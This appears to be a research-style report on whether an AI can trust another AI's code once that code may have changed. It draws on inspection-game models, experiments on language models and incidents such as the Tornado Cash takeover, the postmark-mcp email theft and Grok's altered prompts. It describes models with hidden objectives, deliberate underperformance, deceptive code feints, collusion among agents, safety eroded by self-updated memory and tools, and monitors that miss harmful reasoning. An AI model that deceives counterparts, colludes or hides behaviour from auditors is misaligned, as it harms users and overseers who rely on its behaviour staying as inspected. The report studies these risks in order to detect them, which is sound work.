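| Error rate of the signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
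| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

A 10% error rate discouraged leaders at first, but more of them expanded as they gained experience. Huck and Müller suspected that the decline in the group without errors came from boredom. The experiment ran for five rounds with students, so its evidence is limited, but it suggests that an occasional mistaken reading need not ruin cooperation.

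The signal's errors are random, so the leader in this game cannot choose when they occur, and expanding still makes a favorable signal much more likely. But an owner who secretly changes a program after the inspection gets the favorable signal every time.

### Making renegotiation too expensive to attempt

Courts usually refuse to enforce a clause that forbids the parties to change their contract. In a 1919 case, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) propose a contract that allows renegotiation but makes it too expensive to attempt.

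In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied a problem with contracts that can be renegotiated. An employer cannot see how hard a worker tries, so it ties her pay to results. The worker dislikes this risk, and once she has done the work, the risk no longer serves to motivate her. Both sides would then prefer a flat wage. But if she expects the employer to offer one, she has no reason to work hard.

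Suppose the original contract costs the employer $100 on average, and the worker would be equally satisfied with a flat wage of $90. After the work is done, renegotiation could save the employer $10. The proposed contract prevents this in three steps:

1. If the employer offers new terms, the worker can privately report the offer to the system that runs the original contract.
2. The system tosses a coin and shows only her the result. If she wins, her original contract becomes more generous, and if she loses, it becomes less generous.
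3. She then decides whether to accept the employer's offer. She keeps the original contract if she won and accepts the offer if she lost.

Suppose the improved contract costs the employer $170, and after losing the coin toss the worker would accept a flat wage of $50. The employer would pay $110 on average, more than the $100 it would pay by leaving the contract alone. The $70 increase is larger than the $50 reduction because the worker is averse to risk, so each further gain in her satisfaction costs more than the last. An offer good enough for her to accept after either result would cost the employer even more. The employer therefore makes no offer, nobody tosses the coin, and the worker has a reason to try hard.

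The employer must not learn about the report or the result of the toss before making the offer, or it could adapt the offer to them. But a court must be able to check both later if the original contract takes effect. Attar and colleagues solve this with a standard cryptographic method, in which the worker publishes a scrambled version of her message and reveals the original later. They also provide code for a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that automatically carries out an agreement. *Mediated Renegotiation* (2025), their earlier version, used the same coin toss and argued that the law on duress, which protects people's right to seek advice before signing, would give the worker time to make the report.

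The method works only if the worker has to consent to the change. Attar and colleagues note that it doesn't generally extend to contracts that one side can withdraw alone. It therefore doesn't cover the ordinary case in which an owner updates a program without asking anyone, because the inspector never receives an offer it could report. To use the method, the owner would first have to give the inspector real power to block updates, and that power would itself prevent secret ones.

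Attar and colleagues also mention timelocks, which impose a delay between approving an update and installing it. Suppose the delay is seven days, and the inspector confirms as it pays that no update is waiting. If the counterpart has to deliver within seven days, the code the inspector read will still be running at delivery. This works only if the owner cannot shorten the delay.

### When an unseen change pays

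These results suggest a simple condition for code. Suppose that a secret change costs the owner k points, and that betraying the inspector leads to a penalty of F points with probability p. Once the inspector has cooperated, the owner gets T − k − pF on average with the changed program and R with the original. A purely self-interested owner therefore leaves the code alone if

k + pF ≥ T − R.

Suppose two AIs read each other's source code and then play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If one secretly changes its code to defect while the other cooperates, it gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Cooperation is stable only if the points it loses by making the change, k, plus the expected penalty add up to at least 2. A change that lowers its payoff by half a point and carries a 30% chance of a 5-point penalty just meets this condition, because 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 2. If an AI loses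 nothing by changing its code and nobody punishes the change, the condition fails and both sides defect. Tamper-resistant hardware can increase k by making the code harder to change.

Bargaining theorists have studied commitments that a party can revoke at a known cost. Chlass and Miettinen report that bargainers in these models still reach an efficient agreement, and the commitment typically affects only how they divide the gains. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gains themselves depend on a high enough cost of revoking.

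The condition is harder to meet for software that deals with many inspectors at once. If 1,000 inspectors have cooperated with copies of the same program, one update can gain its owner 2,000 points. A penalty large enough to deter the update in a single deal would be trivial compared with that gain, so the penalty has to grow with the number of deals.

### Reading the code a second time

A second reading just before the inspector acts is worth q(P − S) to it, where q is the probability of a change. If the owner chooses whether to change the code, q depends on how often the owner expects the inspector to check. Suppose the reading costs 0.1 points and reveals any change, and no change can follow it. The inspector defects if it finds a change and otherwise cooperates. The owner decides whether to change the program without knowing whether the inspector will read it again. The inspector's payoff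 comes first:

| | Owner leaves the code alone | Owner changes the code |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector reads again | 2.9, 3 | 0.9, 1 |
| Inspector does not read again | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |

In equilibrium, the owner randomizes whether to change the code and the inspector randomizes whether to reread it, each at a rate that makes the other indifferent between the two options. They must randomize because no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector never rereads the code, the owner changes it. If the owner always changes it, the inspector should reread it, but then the owner should leave it alone, which makes rereading unnecessary.

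Let y be the probability that the inspector reads again. Changing the code earns the owner 5(1 − y) + y = 5 − 4y on average, and leaving it alone earns 3. These are equal when

y = (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

The inspector is indifferent when the second reading is worth exactly what it costs, which is when

q = 0.1/(P − S) = 0.1.

The inspector therefore checks half the time, and the owner still changes the code 10% of the time. The inspector averages 2.7 points, but could get 3 if the owner were unable to change the code. The inspector should stop trusting an unchecked counterpart when the probability of a change reaches 2/3. Because 10% is far below that, cooperation continues despite occasional betrayals.

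A penalty for changes that the second reading uncovers makes the inspector check less often, but it doesn't affect how often the owner changes the code. If the owner also loses F points when caught, changing the code earns 5 − (4 + F)y, and the inspector's rate of checking falls to 2/(4 + F). The inspector's payoffs are the same as before, so q remains 0.1.

| Penalty F | Inspector reads again | Owner changes the code | Owner changes it and is not caught |
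|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 25% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 16 | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The inspector responds to the penalty by checking less, so more betrayals succeed. Its average payoff remains 2.7 whatever the penalty. The rate of changes, q, does fall to 1% if reading the code takes only 0.01 points from the inspector's payoff. Transferring the penalty points to the inspector also lowers q, because it gives the inspector more reason to check. With a penalty of 4, the value of catching a change rises from 1 point to 5, and q falls to 2%. A penalty of more than 2 points that always follows a betrayal, whether or not the inspector read the code again, would stop the changes altogether.

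Game theorists call these situations inspection games and have used them to study arms control and policing since the 1960s. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same point about crime in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), where he argued that heavier penalties lead the police to check less often without reducing how often people break the law. The result depends on each side adjusting fully to the other, so the 10% figure is not a forecast for real software.

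The inspector does better if it can commit to a rate of checking, an approach Michael Maschler studied in 1966. If it commits to rereading the code 51% of the time, a change earns the owner only 2.96 points on average, so the owner leaves the code alone. The inspector then averages about 2.95 points. But once the inspector is confident that the code is unchanged, it has a reason to skip the reading and avoid losing points on it, so the owner also has to trust the inspector to keep its commitment.

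Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a related result for contests in which the second player can pay for a more precise signal about the leader's move. In one equilibrium with randomized strategies, the leader keeps the full value of its commitment. The owner in the re-inspection game likewise averages 3 points, the same as if it could bind itself, but the inspector loses 0.3.

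If the owner can still replace the program between the second reading and the delivery, checking more often before payment will not deter the owner, who can wait until the checks are over.

### Repeated dealings and reputation

An inspector that expects to deal with the same counterpart again can do without reading its code. It can cooperate until the counterpart betrays it and then defect in every later deal. Let w be the probability that each deal is followed by another. A counterpart that always cooperates expects 3/(1 − w) points in total. One that defects now expects 5 points at once and 1 point in each later deal, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

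w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

This fraction equals the rate of checking in the re-inspection game. In both cases, the owner weighs a gain of 2 points against the risk of losing a further 4.

The argument fails if both sides know which deal will be the last. The counterpart will defect in the last deal, so it has nothing to lose by defecting in the one before, and so on back to the first. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a little doubt about the other player's character can restore cooperation for most of the game.

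An inspection could provide this doubt. Suppose the inspector and the counterpart will make ten deals, and the inspector thinks the counterpart is either a lasting conditional cooperator, with a probability of at least 1/3, or purely selfish. A selfish counterpart that defects in the first deal reveals itself and gets 5 + 9 = 14 points. If it cooperates nine times and defects in the last deal, it gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, so it imitates a cooperator until then. The inspector can reasonably cooperate even in the last deal, because the chance of betrayal is no more than 2/3. But it learns nothing about the tenth deal from the first nine, since both kinds of counterpart would have cooperated in them.

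The two sides can renegotiate even the threat to stop cooperating. After a betrayal, each would get 3 points per deal by cooperating again and only 1 by continuing to defect, so the counterpart may expect forgiveness. Miller and Watson describe a line of research in which an arrangement is acceptable only if the players would never jointly abandon it. An inspector could make its threat more believable by demanding compensation before it resumes trading, because it would then gain from insisting on the punishment.

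Reputation also works only if the inspector can recognize the counterpart. If an owner can retire a program with a bad record and release the same code under another name, the owner loses little by betraying the inspector. The consequences would be harder to escape if the owner lost a deposit after a betrayal, or if the reputation were attached to the company instead of the program.

### Where code differs from a contract

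When applied to code, the economic models in some respects overstate how hard it is to change a commitment. Changing a contract usually requires both parties to agree, and disagreement or ignorance can prevent a deal. A program's owner can often change it alone, so the obstacles that Dewatripont, Caillaud and colleagues, and Gerratana and Koçkesen studied may not exist.

Code also has advantages over contracts. A contract gives an agent a reason to act but doesn't force it to, whereas a short program that releases payment on delivery will do so as long as it keeps running. Code can also respond to details that no court could verify, including the inspector's own code, as the conditional cooperators in program games do. An inspector that keeps an exact copy of the code it read can later compare it with the code that acted, if someone kept a reliable record of the code that acted.

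In these models, every change is also a decision by someone who weighs the gains and losses. But a counterpart's behavior may change without anyone deciding to change it, because its memory has grown or a routine update had an unexpected side effect. Penalties may encourage the owner to test updates more carefully, but they cannot deter a change nobody intended. An inspector therefore has to add the chance of accidental change to the chance of betrayal, even if the owner has every reason to keep its word.

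## Experiments with language models that read code or change after testing

An inspector needs to estimate how often it will misjudge a program it has read and how often a counterpart's behavior changes afterwards. Neither rate can be derived from theory, but separate experiments with language models have measured something close to each. Many of the models date from 2025. Newer ones probably read code better, so today's inspectors may make fewer errors than those experiments found, but it's unclear whether newer models also change less.

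### Predicting what a program will do

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests 12 language models on 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and average 76 lines of code. A model reads a program's code and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran every program to get the correct answers.

Comments and names in code can reveal what a program does, so the researchers also prepared one version without comments or meaningful class names, and another with random strings in place of all names. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models.

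| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, answering at once | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

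The better models evidently followed the logic of the code, since they did nearly as well without the names. All the models did worse on the 85 programs that make random choices.

The share of approved programs that will cooperate depends on how common cooperative programs are, as well as on the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right 88% of the time about cooperative and uncooperative programs alike. If half of all programs are cooperative, 12% of those it approves will defect at some point. But if only one program in five is cooperative, the model correctly approves 17.6% of all programs and wrongly approves 9.6%, so about 35% of the approved programs will defect. An inspector could accept that rate in the mild game, where the limit on q is 2/3, but not in the harsh one, where it is 2/13.

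Because the opponent's moves were fixed in advance, the inspector could avoid most of these errors by running the program, as the researchers did. The test therefore doesn't cover counterparts whose inputs are unknown.

### Programs that models write for each other

In a second experiment in the same paper, two copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs that played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Before a match, each model saw the program its opponent had used in the previous match and then wrote a new one. The new program could also read the opponent's current code during play.

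A model therefore planned its strategy around code that its opponent was about to replace, though its program could still check the replacement. Programs checked their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The models still responded to each other, and only 9.9% of later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. But the models mostly wrote their response into the program in advance or relied on how the opponent had played. Such a program may be wrong for the opponent's next version because it was written to suit the previous one.

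The researchers gave each model one of three goals. Some models only had to maximize their score. Others had to do so cooperatively, without deceiving or harming the opponent, and the rest could mislead the opponent, including through how their code looked. All three kinds generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents.

In GPT-4o's classification of the strategies, cooperative models relied mainly on defensive measures, while deceptive models attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints more than rarely. But GPT-4o was also given each program's plan in plain language, which opponents never saw. In one run, the plan was to make the program look simpler than it was. The experiment did not measure how often an inspector, who would have only the code, would notice such a feint.

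The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of model became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive models. The programs became simpler from match to match, and many ended up close to Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins and lost points when an opponent took coins of their color. The programs became more complex in this game, and models that only maximized their score took over. Cooperation may therefore be easier to sustain in games where a simple program can cooperate, and simple programs are also easier to inspect.

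A smaller experiment tested whether models could avoid the weakness of CliqueBot, which defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3, without agreeing on the code beforehand, each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of 306 cases after a round of mutual cooperation. This may be weak evidence about reading code, because the instructions suggested falling back on Tit-for-Tat, which would also continue cooperating.

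In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best reply to it. The model revised its reply using error messages and scores, and then the other player did the same. The researchers chose programs over neural networks because a network's weights are hard to compare. Rearranging the units changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

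The players quickly found the best outcome in three simple games where both always receive the same payoff. In a harder task, where two players had to collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in the later stages. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging code this way suits settings where nobody gains by deceiving, so their games don't test whether an inspector can detect a bad counterpart.

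One of their games does show how much an outdated reading can hurt even partners with identical goals. These are the payoffs that both players receive:

| | Counterpart plays 1 | Counterpart plays 2 | Counterpart plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Inspector plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Inspector plays 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Suppose the inspector has read that the counterpart will play 1. The inspector's best reply is also 1, for a payoff of 11. But if an update has since made the counterpart play 2, both get −30. If the probability of that update is q, playing 1 earns 11 − 41q on average, and the cautious choice, 3, earns 6q. The inspector should therefore play 1 only if q is below 11/47, or about 23%.

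### Audits for hidden behavior

The programs in these games were short and readable. If the counterpart is a neural network, the inspector has to discover what it tends to do, much as an auditor would. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams examine a model trained with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and three teams discovered the objective. In another auditing exercise that year, the models' answers alone were not enough to identify which models deliberately underperformed.

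Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring one country's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

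The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to generate varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but never matched the best methods that only ran the model. An inspector that holds the counterpart's weights can use both kinds of tool, but judging by this study, its main advantage would be that it could run the model as often and in as many ways as it liked.

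Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool revealed activity related to the tests' format, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, it ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that its counterpart has a hidden tendency to defect, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining probability is

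0.2(1 − d)/(0.2(1 − d) + 0.8),

where d is the audit's success rate. With d at 58%, a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to 9.5%. With d at 22.2%, it lowers it only to 16.3%, which is still above the limit of 2/13 for the harsh game.

The value of d for an inspector could be higher or lower. The investigator had to name the particular behavior, while an inspector may only need to notice that something is wrong. A more capable investigator might also do better. But the investigator knew that every model had a hidden behavior, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behavior added by narrow training may be easier to find than behavior that develops more diffusely.

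### Training on one task that changes behavior on others

An owner may retrain a counterpart for a reason unrelated to the inspector, such as making it better at programming, and the update may also change the counterpart's willingness to cooperate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of insecure computer code and found that the models then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code.

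*Your Agent May Misevolve* reports that training can make models less safe even when the training data is not harmful. The paper tests models that invent programming problems for themselves and learn by solving them. After this training, every model handled harmful requests less safely. In a repeat run of 200 steps, with two models tested every ten steps, the decline was gradual. A different agent, which learned to operate a computer, lost its tendency to avoid fraudulent websites.

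The damage was hard to undo. For one of the models, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level. If an owner says it has corrected a harmful side effect of an update, an inspector should therefore test the corrected version before relying on it.

None of these tests measured cooperation with another AI, but they show that an inspector can't judge the effects of an update from the subject of the training data. The inspector would have to retest the behavior it relies on, even if the owner changed the weights for an unrelated and harmless reason.

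### Changes in memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also describes a programming agent with fixed weights, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, that writes down lessons from completed tasks and consults them later. Before it had recorded any lessons, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

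These changes can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved much the same until about the 60th, when its safety dropped sharply. Shortly before, it had granted a customer an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it seems to have learned that refunds earn high ratings. The simulation used only ten test questions at each stage, so the exact timing is unreliable. But an inspector that had watched only the first 50 conversations would have seen no sign of the coming change.

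Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in simulated household tasks, where they tested agents every 20 steps. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. If much of the change comes early, an inspector learns more from a counterpart that has been working for a while than from a newly installed one.

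In another experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a program searched for a better way to organize an agent's work on programming tasks and chose a workflow that produced three answers and combined them into one. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favored detailed answers, including harmful ones. An inspector could have read every line of this workflow without seeing anything wrong, so it would also have needed to test the agent.

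Tools that an agent makes for itself carry a similar risk. The researchers gave agents built on eight language models 25 pairs of related tasks. An agent could write a tool for the harmless first task and reuse it in the second, where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Some tools were faulty, while others were sound but used without the necessary checks. The experiment didn't include agents that started the second task from scratch for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the danger came from reuse.

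### What agents learn from success

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied whether rewards after deployment can override what a model learned in training. They trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a programming tool for mathematics. The tool helped with hard problems but cost more than working without it. They then added a record of the model's past results, mostly successes on easy problems, to its prompt.

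The version that initially used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems used it on 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's tool use also fell, from 45.2% to 24.8%, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%. Accuracy rose and fell between rounds, so small differences may be due to chance. The drop in tool use is large enough to take seriously, and it happened without any change to the weights.

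In another experiment, eight agents decided in each round whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. Otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. The researchers had trained some of the models not to collude. When two or four colluders were enough, collusion tended to spread over three rounds, even among the trained models. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged collusion, and it often almost disappeared. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight.

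Han and colleagues interpret this as an erosion of what the models learned in training. It could also be an unchanged rule responding to new evidence. If p is the probability that enough agents will collude, colluding is profitable on average when

1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1,

which means when p is above 1/2. An agent that has just seen five others succeed has good reason to think so. An inspector that knew the agents' decision rule could have predicted the change from the results of the first round, though not before that round took place.

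Training held up better in a third experiment, in which two groups of agents bargained over a number that one group wanted to raise and the other to lower. Agents sometimes moved the number against their own side's interest. Over six rounds, these lapses became more common with the original model and GPT-4.1-mini but remained rare with the version trained to keep to its role. Later experience therefore does not always override training.

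### How often a safe agent becomes unsafe

To estimate q, the inspector needs to know both how an agent behaves after a change and how the same agent would have behaved without the change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) made this comparison by pairing each self-updating agent with a frozen copy. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records, and they ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.6 Luna. Depending on the test, they could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not their weights.

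In the final tests, the self-updating agents completed 47.2% of their tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies. But they also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, for instance by revealing private information or acting without permission, while the frozen copies did so in none. The safety comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had searched for tasks that the frozen copy would handle safely and the self-updating agent would not.

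A fairer comparison includes all 3,435 tasks that they tried during the search:

| | Frozen copy was safe | Frozen copy was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updating agent was safe | 2,088 | 242 |
| Self-updating agent was unsafe | 514 | 591 |

If the frozen copy represents the counterpart on the day of the inspection, the inspector would have seen no unsafe behavior on 2,602 of these tasks. The self-updating agent behaved unsafely on 514 of them, or about 20%. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since a language model can respond differently each time it runs. Only the frozen copy failed on 242 other tasks, which gives an idea of how often this happens. If chance also caused about 242 of the self-updating agent's 514 failures, updates would account for the other 272, or roughly 10% of the 2,602 tasks.

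An inspector that loses 10 points if betrayed could accept a q of 10% but not 20%. Neither figure is a forecast, because the search favored tasks on which self-updating agents fail, which makes the estimate too high for ordinary work. Revealing a medical record is also a different kind of failure from taking payment and not delivering.

Failure rates also varied by type of update. In the 720 final tests, agents that changed their tools failed 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those that changed their instructions and 37.1% for those that changed their memory procedures. One agent had written a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. An inspector that can't forbid all updates might therefore start by forbidding changes to tools.

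If the counterpart shares its reasoning, the inspector could also check it for signs of trouble. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read Kimi K2.5's reasoning and caught 56 of 79 harmful responses, but wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught only 54.8% of the harmful responses that involved tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

### Keeping a record of every version

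The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version on programming tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would have to prove that a rewrite is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps an archive of earlier versions and can return to any of them to make further changes.

An inspector could use such an archive to find the version it had read and see every change since. It could then concentrate on the changes that affect the promised action instead of rereading the whole program. But the programming tests don't measure whether a new version would keep an agreement, and the archive helps only if it is complete and the inspector can read it before acting.

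Chen and colleagues recommend keeping each version of the agent and a record of how the agent selected each update, which can reveal a series of individually reasonable choices that together make the agent unsafe. They describe this drift as a possibility and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

### A direct test

None of these experiments requires an AI to risk something of real value on what it read in a counterpart's code after the counterpart has changed unseen. The program games come closest, but every player knew that its opponent would write new code before the next match, and only points were at stake.

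Researchers could test this by combining existing methods. In the game where a player can send $3 to a second player, who receives $6 and may return $4, the sender could inspect the second player a week before they play. Half of the second players would stay unchanged during that week, and the other half would continue to learn from their work. The sender would not know which group its counterpart belonged to. The difference in how often the two groups returned the money would measure the effect of later changes. How much the senders risked would show whether their trust matched the danger.

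Detecting a small risk would take a large sample. If 300 cooperative counterparts each worked for a day and none became a defector, the researchers could conclude with about 95% confidence that the daily risk was below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

This would measure only accidental change. To measure how often owners deliberately replace a program after an inspector has come to trust it, the study would need owners who can update programs secretly and keep the money they gain.

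## Software and AI services changed after approval

Outside the laboratory, people have repeatedly relied on software that had changed since someone examined or approved it. Four well-documented cases since 2023 involve an online organization's voting system, an email tool for AI agents, a chatbot's instructions, and language models that companies offer under an unchanged name. No AI read another's code in these cases, but each shows how an approval can go out of date.

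### Code that changed after a vote

Tornado Cash is a service that mixes many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Holders of its token, TORN, vote on changes to its software. On May 20, 2023, they approved an upgrade that was supposedly the same as one they had passed before, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. CoinDesk (2023) reported that the proposal imitated the earlier one but contained extra code that allowed its logic to be updated, and the update gave an attacker control of the votes.

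The attacker now had 1.2 million votes, more than all the legitimate voters together. A security researcher known as samczsun described the takeover publicly within about a day, but the attacker had already begun to withdraw other people's tokens and sell them. The attacker took 483,000 TORN in total, which Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, valued at about $2.17 million, or $4.50 each. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023), the attacker swapped most of them for only $890,000 worth of another cryptocurrency, or about $2 each. The mixing service kept working.

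The attacker then proposed to give up the extra votes, and the proposal passed on May 26 by 517,000 votes to none. The result is poor evidence that the voters trusted the offer. Unchained quoted one member who pointed out that they had no choice, and another who noted that the attacker had also voted for the proposal.

The blog post *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023) describes a weakness in the approval itself. Voters read a written description of a proposal but approve its code, and it is hard to tell from code exactly what it will do in every case. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that organizations that vote on code this way should have outsiders audit it. He added that auditing every proposal is expensive and slows voting.

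Before the vote, a careful reader could have found the provision for updating the logic, though not necessarily what the update would contain. An inspector could refuse any program with such a provision. It could also compare the code with the approved version just before the upgrade took effect, but this would work only if nobody could change the code afterward.

### An email tool that turned harmful

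AI assistants often use separate programs to send emails or search databases. Many of these programs follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools. In September 2025, a developer published one called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. It let assistants send emails through the delivery company Postmark. Postmark later said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published an MCP tool on npm.

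Koi, a security company, reported that the package's first fifteen versions worked as intended. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which secretly sent a copy of every outgoing email to the developer. Koi's automated scanner flagged the change. When Koi contacted the developer, the developer did not answer but deleted the package from npm. The deletion did not help people who had already installed the package, because their copies kept running.

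Koi warned that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful, but in this case the fifteen harmless versions covered only two days. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to September 15, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the harmful version, 1.0.16, to September 17. Koi published its report on September 25, so the public had no warning for about eight days. An inspector should judge a counterpart's record by how long and how heavily others have used it, since an owner can release new versions at will.

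Nobody knows how many emails the developer received. The package had been downloaded 1,643 times. Koi guessed that about 300 organizations were using it and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which would make 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs, and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

The change was easy to see. Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and found only one notable difference, a change of two lines, one of which added the hidden recipient. But in the copy of version 1.0.18 that Snyk reproduced, one file gave the version as 1.0.14 and a comment in the main program gave it as 1.0.0. An inspector should therefore compare the files themselves and ignore the version numbers inside them.

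A single reading can be enough when a package is harmful from the start. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of faulty and malicious software, describes a more recent package that imitated an official tool for connecting agents to databases and sent details of the user's computer to an outside address as soon as the user installed it. An inspector that read the code before installing it could have avoided the package without checking again.

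### Changes to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message. Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

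Users noticed the odd answers, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI already had a process for reviewing prompt changes, but whoever made this one got around it, and the company did not explain how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

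xAI promised three measures after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and it would have a team watch for problems around the clock.

These measures did not prevent another failure in July. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI reversed changes to Grok's prompts after the chatbot gave racist responses. xAI said that an update to code outside the language model had made Grok echo users' extremist posts, and that the update had been active for 16 hours.

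Publishing a chatbot's prompt lets outsiders compare it with later versions. But they cannot confirm that the chatbot is running the published prompt, since an employee could secretly edit the running prompt without changing the published copy. They also cannot tell from the prompt whether the rest of the software has changed.

Short-lived changes are also easy to miss. An inspector who tests a chatbot once a day at a random time has a 21% chance of testing while the change is in place if it lasts five hours, and a 67% chance if it lasts 16 hours. Even then, the test must cover the behavior that changed. Users caught the May change quickly because it affected answers to unrelated questions. If it had affected only a few rare questions, it might have lasted much longer.

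### Language models that change under the same name

Many AI agents depend on a language model that runs on another company's computers. The agent requests the model by name, and the company can change the model that responds to that name. If the model's weights are public, a customer can run its own copy and compare its answers with the company's. The customer cannot just check whether the answers are identical, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

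Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. The customer sends the same prompts, for instance 25 of them, to the service and to a reference copy, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from both.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. It calculates the average agreement between two reference answers, plus the average between two answers from the service, minus twice the average between one answer of each kind.
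4. It works out how often chance alone would produce a result this large.

If both sources run the same model in the same way, the result in step 3 should be close to zero. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers agree at 12 positions, two service answers also agree at 12, but a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, which suggests that the two sources differ.

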